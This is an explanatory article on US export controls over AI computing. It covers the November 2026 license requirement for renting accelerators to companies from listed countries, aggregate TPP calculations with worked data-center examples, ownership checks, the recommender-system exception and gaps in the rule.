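A US register wouldn't include the accelerators that China makes for itself. ChinaTalk estimates that these already make up half of the computing power inside China. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The usual reply is that the amounts are small by world standards. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 accelerators in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even on these assumptions, which it calls very aggressive, Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and selling in larger numbers.

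This is a good argument that controls still limit China, but the gap could narrow if Chinese factories got better machines. Chinese-made chips are easier to count than smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's high estimate for Chinese-made chips is about twice its low one, compared with seven times for smuggled chips. Foreign governments can therefore estimate the number of Chinese-made chips reasonably well, even though they can't track or withhold them.

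### Better algorithms

Chip counts are a less reliable guide to what AI developers can build if developers learn to do more with each chip. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result every year, a model that takes 32,500 H100s to train in 90 days would take about 4,100 after three years and 1,000 after five. A cluster of 1,000 is much easier to hide and to fill with smuggled chips. Sastry and colleagues also point out that some specialized models could be dangerous with very little computing power.

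Defenders of compute governance can answer that the companies with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too, so the most capable models will probably continue to need very large clusters. That supports rules about the newest and strongest models, but it doesn't help with a particular dangerous ability, which takes less compute every year and eventually comes within reach of buyers too small to appear in any register. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses need other kinds of regulation, and recommend regular reviews of which hardware the controls cover. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would work for a while, but each reduction would bring in more universities and ordinary companies, and eventually the gaming GPUs and server processors that the rules were supposed to leave alone.

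## How the rules apply to rented computing

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about very large computing clusters, including those they rented out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main current US rule on rented computing took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license when a data center outside the United States gives companies headquartered in China or other listed countries access to more than about 750 H100s. Most server processors don't count toward that total, so the rule doesn't affect most ordinary hosting.

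### The October 2023 reporting threshold

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, were connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

The order didn't specify a numerical precision. The threshold was 101,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s if counted in 16-bit operations, but 50,500 H100s or 11,000 B200s if counted in the fastest format each chip supports. An owner of 20,000 B200s could therefore have argued that they were above or below the threshold.

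Server processors were unlikely to reach the threshold, because that would have taken 1.2 million EPYC 9996s in one building. The link condition alone wouldn't have excluded them, because some new servers without accelerators have 200-gigabit ports.

BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. The Commerce Department had also proposed making US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. Neither rule was final when Trump revoked the order.

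### What a provider's own records show

Speed and links are facts that a provider already knows, because it needs them to set prices and send bills. It can separate most AI rental from ordinary hosting using four items in its records:

- **Type of instance.** The provider knows whether a virtual machine runs on a server processor alone or has accelerators attached.
- **Number of accelerators.** One H100 might serve a small chatbot, but a thousand suggest a model developer.
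- **Links.** Customers who train large models need their accelerators close together on a fast network.
- **Duration.** A large training run keeps its chips busy for weeks.

Without looking at any of a customer's data, a provider can calculate the most operations the customer could have done by multiplying the number of chips rented by each chip's peak throughput and the rental time.

| Customer | Rented capacity | Links | Period | Most 16-bit operations possible |
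|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | 4 virtual CPUs on an EPYC 9996 | Ordinary network | 1 year | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Service that summarizes documents | 8 H100s | NVLink in one server | 1 year | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Model developer | 1,024 B200s | NVLink, and a fast network between servers | 90 days | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

None of the three could have done a training run of 10²⁶ operations on this capacity. But the provider can't tell from the records whether a customer is doing AI. A physicist who rents 1,024 B200s for a simulation has the same records as the model developer. A customer can also spread its rentals over several accounts or buy from a reseller, so the provider has to know who is behind each account.

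### The license requirement of November 2026

Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a license to buy advanced accelerators anywhere in the world. The rules were less clear about renting them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for accelerators fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, where new data centers served Chinese customers.

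The new section 744.24 of the export rules still controls shipments of hardware, but the license requirement now depends on who will use the hardware remotely. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies that are headquartered in the listed countries or have an ultimate parent there. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exceptions apply.

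The listed countries are Macau and the members of country group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 members: China, North Korea, Burma, Cambodia and Afghanistan in Asia; Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Yemen in the Middle East; Russia and Belarus in Europe; Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Haiti in the Americas; and Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in Africa. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong. National Law Review gives the number of members as 22, so a provider should check the current list at BIS.

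The requirement can also apply long after a sale. If a foreign data center starts providing this much computing to a listed company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. The owner or operator then needs a license, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

### Calculating aggregate TPP

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP (speed multiplied by bit length) of all the controlled chips in a group:

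**aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP per chip, added up over all models**

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a data center over the threshold. The common figure of 750 comes from rounding the TPP to 16,000. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, and 12,000,000 / 36,000 = 333.3, so the threshold falls at the 334th chip. That many chips require 42 servers with eight B200s each, or five racks with 72 each.

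At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than a hundredth of the 2023 reporting threshold. The 334 B200s needed to reach that total draw only about 600 kilowatts, at 1.8 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. By comparison, BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review.

The threshold is a computing speed, so the length of a rental doesn't affect whether a customer exceeds it. A customer that rents 758 H100s for a day is over the threshold, while one that rents 757 for a year is under it, although the second could do about 365 times as much arithmetic.

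### A provider that rents out both kinds of chip

Suppose a provider in Frankfurt rents four kinds of chip to the German subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer.

| Rented to the subsidiary | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 15,832 | 6,332,800 | Yes |
| 120 B200s | 36,000 | 4,320,000 | Yes |
| 5,000 EPYC 9996s | 1,337 | 6,685,000 | No |
| 1,000 Xeon 6980Ps | 4,194 | 4,194,000 | Only if ECCN 3A090 covers them |

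The accelerators' TPP adds up to 10,652,800, which is below the threshold. Including the EPYCs would bring the total to 17.3 million, but they don't fall under 3A090. According to WilmerHale, aggregate TPP covers only the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. National Law Review likewise calculates the TPP of a rack with 72 B200s as 72 × 36,000 and adds nothing for the server processors.

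The outcome in this case depends on whether the Xeons count toward the total. With their matrix units (AMX) running at 2 gigahertz, they appear to meet the thresholds for paragraph b of 3A090, as calculated earlier, and section 744.24 covers both paragraphs a and b. If they count, the total is 14.8 million and the next shipment of controlled chips to this data center needs a license. If they don't, the provider can add up to 10 more servers with eight H100s each for this customer. The provider should get Intel's classification of the Xeons before calculating the total.

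The provider also has to decide which customers' capacity to add together. Katten describes the threshold as applying to computing for "a" company from a listed country and recommends tracking the total for each group of related customers. Other law firms write "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s, their combined total would be 12.7 million, which is over the threshold, but neither would exceed it alone. Until BIS settles this, it is safer to add them together.

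### Linked data centers

The rule counts capacity across "linked data centers", whose connection can be purely digital, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Such sites are becoming more common. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) explains that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers, partly because one site can't get enough power. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart into one GPU cluster. If a similar pair outside the United States rented 400 H100s at each site to a Chinese company, all 800 would count toward the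 threshold and together exceed it.

How the rules apply is less clear when a provider's sites share only a login system and a backup service. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computing that serves customers from listed countries separate from the rest.

### Checking who owns the customer

A company selling chips to a data center must get information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data center can't or won't answer, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use and must resolve the doubt about how the chips will be used before shipping them.

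The Frankfurt provider has to trace the subsidiary's ownership up to the Chinese parent, even when the contract has a German address. It also has to ask what its other customers do with the chips, because the rule covers computing "for" a listed company as well as computing sold to it. Holland & Knight give the example of a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

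The ownership question covers more customers than the license requirement does. A company has to disclose even a small Chinese shareholder, though having one doesn't make its headquarters Chinese. Because the check concerns the data center's customers in general, a cautious seller might also ask about the ownership of those who rent only server processors, such as the clinic and the school, although none of their capacity counts. BIS could prevent this by limiting the check to customers with access to controlled chips.

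An older control applies alongside the new one, whatever the amount of computing. BIS now interprets a 2023 provision as requiring a license if a listed company remotely uses more than half of a data center's total computing. A site with 700 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, is below 12,000,000 TPP but would still need a license under this test. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says the provision has always had this meaning and that companies in violation should voluntarily disclose the violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, which seems fair because BIS had earlier advised that renting was not subject to the rules.

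### The 90-day period

Data centers that already provided this much computing to listed companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS says that those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The 90-day period applies to data centers with existing customers, and a separate 30-day period applies to shipments already on their way on November 19. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the 90 days as a period for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

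An operator has to obtain the license within 90 days, so applying on time may not be enough. Legal 500 lists as an open question what happens to operators who apply and get no answer. An operator with a large Chinese customer should plan for possibly having to reduce that customer's capacity in February.

### Recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to computing used exclusively for a commercial recommender system (software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content). BIS must first receive a report of the arrangement that includes the customer and the aggregate TPP. BIS says it made the exception because such systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

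The Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to choose which shoes to show each visitor. It couldn't use the exception for a chatbot that answers questions about those shoes, because the exception doesn't cover systems that generate new text, images or software. If the retailer also trained a chatbot on the rented H100s at night, it would lose the exception for those chips.

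A provider can't tell from its billing records whether a customer is running a recommendation system or training a model, because both can use the same chips and links for the same number of hours. The provider would have to take the customer's word or monitor the work, an intrusion that counting chips avoids.

Katten points out that the rule's own explanation contradicts the exception by stating that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license.

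### The five added countries

The rule separately requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. This requirement targets smuggling rather than renting. BIS can add other countries, and it considers each country's own export controls when it reviews an application.

US-headquartered companies are exempt, but each month those who sell to them must report the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The exemption doesn't cover the data-center control. A US cloud company could receive 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a license if it served local customers, but the shipment would need one if the company planned to rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer.

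Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as another destination with a new license requirement, while Legal 500 stresses that the country keeps favorable treatment, since BIS presumes approval and some preapproved recipients need no license.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence. The gap in Malaysia's trade records and the missing servers of Singapore's Megaspeed provide some public evidence for those two countries, but neither concerns Brazil.

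### The government's case and the objections

The government argues that companies shouldn't be able to rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is just as useful to a foreign military as one trained on chips in Shanghai. In April, ChinaTalk's median estimate was that Chinese companies rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad. Even its later, lower estimate would be a large gap in the controls.

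The first objection is cost. Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, sellers and cloud providers. Counting capacity should be cheap, since providers already bill for it. Tracing ownership is harder, especially through resellers and investment funds. Most customers are far below the threshold (eight H100s amount to 1% of it), so a provider could start with its largest accounts. But this could miss small customers that share a hidden parent and together exceed the threshold.

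Splitting capacity among unrelated providers is harder for BIS to prevent. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten providers, as long as it used no more than half of any data center. These chips would be awkward for training one large model, because sending the gradients of a 70-billion-weight model once over a 10-gigabit connection takes almost two minutes, and ordinary training exchanges them after every step. The split hardly matters for running models, because each site can serve its own users.

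WilmerHale question whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would have given the agency explicit power over remote access. The rule also binds a German operator that bought its chips years ago and has no business in the United States.

BIS's main leverage over such an operator is its control of future supply. The agency threatens to add violators to the Entity List and to restrict exports to countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should deter a provider that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, but less so one that already has all the accelerators it needs.

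### What the rule leaves free

Chinese companies can still rent accelerators inside the United States. According to the National Law Review, the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and chips in a US data center have not left the country. A Chinese developer barred from renting 1,000 B200s in Singapore could therefore rent them in Virginia without violating this rule. The government can defend the difference because US authorities can more easily inspect a site in Virginia or order it to cut off a customer. But no rule requires the provider to report such a customer, though the unfinished 2024 proposal would have.

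Processors outside 3A090 don't count, wherever they are. The uncounted EPYCs in the Frankfurt example could still do useful AI work. At the speed limits calculated earlier for a 70-billion-weight model, 5,000 EPYC 9996s could answer about 9 million questions an hour, each with a 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer. The 400 H100s and 120 B200s could answer about 10 million. The EPYCs would cost more than six times as much per hour, and each user would wait longer, but the customer wouldn't need a license under section 744.24, however many it rented.

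Training is different, as the earlier example of a 10²⁶-operation run showed. Together, the 5,000 EPYCs have the same peak 16-bit performance as only about 425 H100s, before accounting for any network delays.

The H20 is a more serious omission. It falls just below the 3A090 thresholds, so 10,000 of these chips in a Japanese data center would add nothing to aggregate TPP, even though they generate text quickly. BIS could close this gap without rewriting the rule by notifying companies that specified items need a license for this use, much as it did for H20 sales in April 2025.

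For ordinary hosting, the remaining risk comes from processors that fall under 3A090. If the Xeon 6980P falls under paragraph b, 2,862 of them reach the threshold, even if they only run web servers. Those chips have about 366,000 cores in total. Most customers would never rent that many, but a Chinese cloud company with customers in Europe might. It could avoid the problem by renting EPYCs or smaller Xeons instead.
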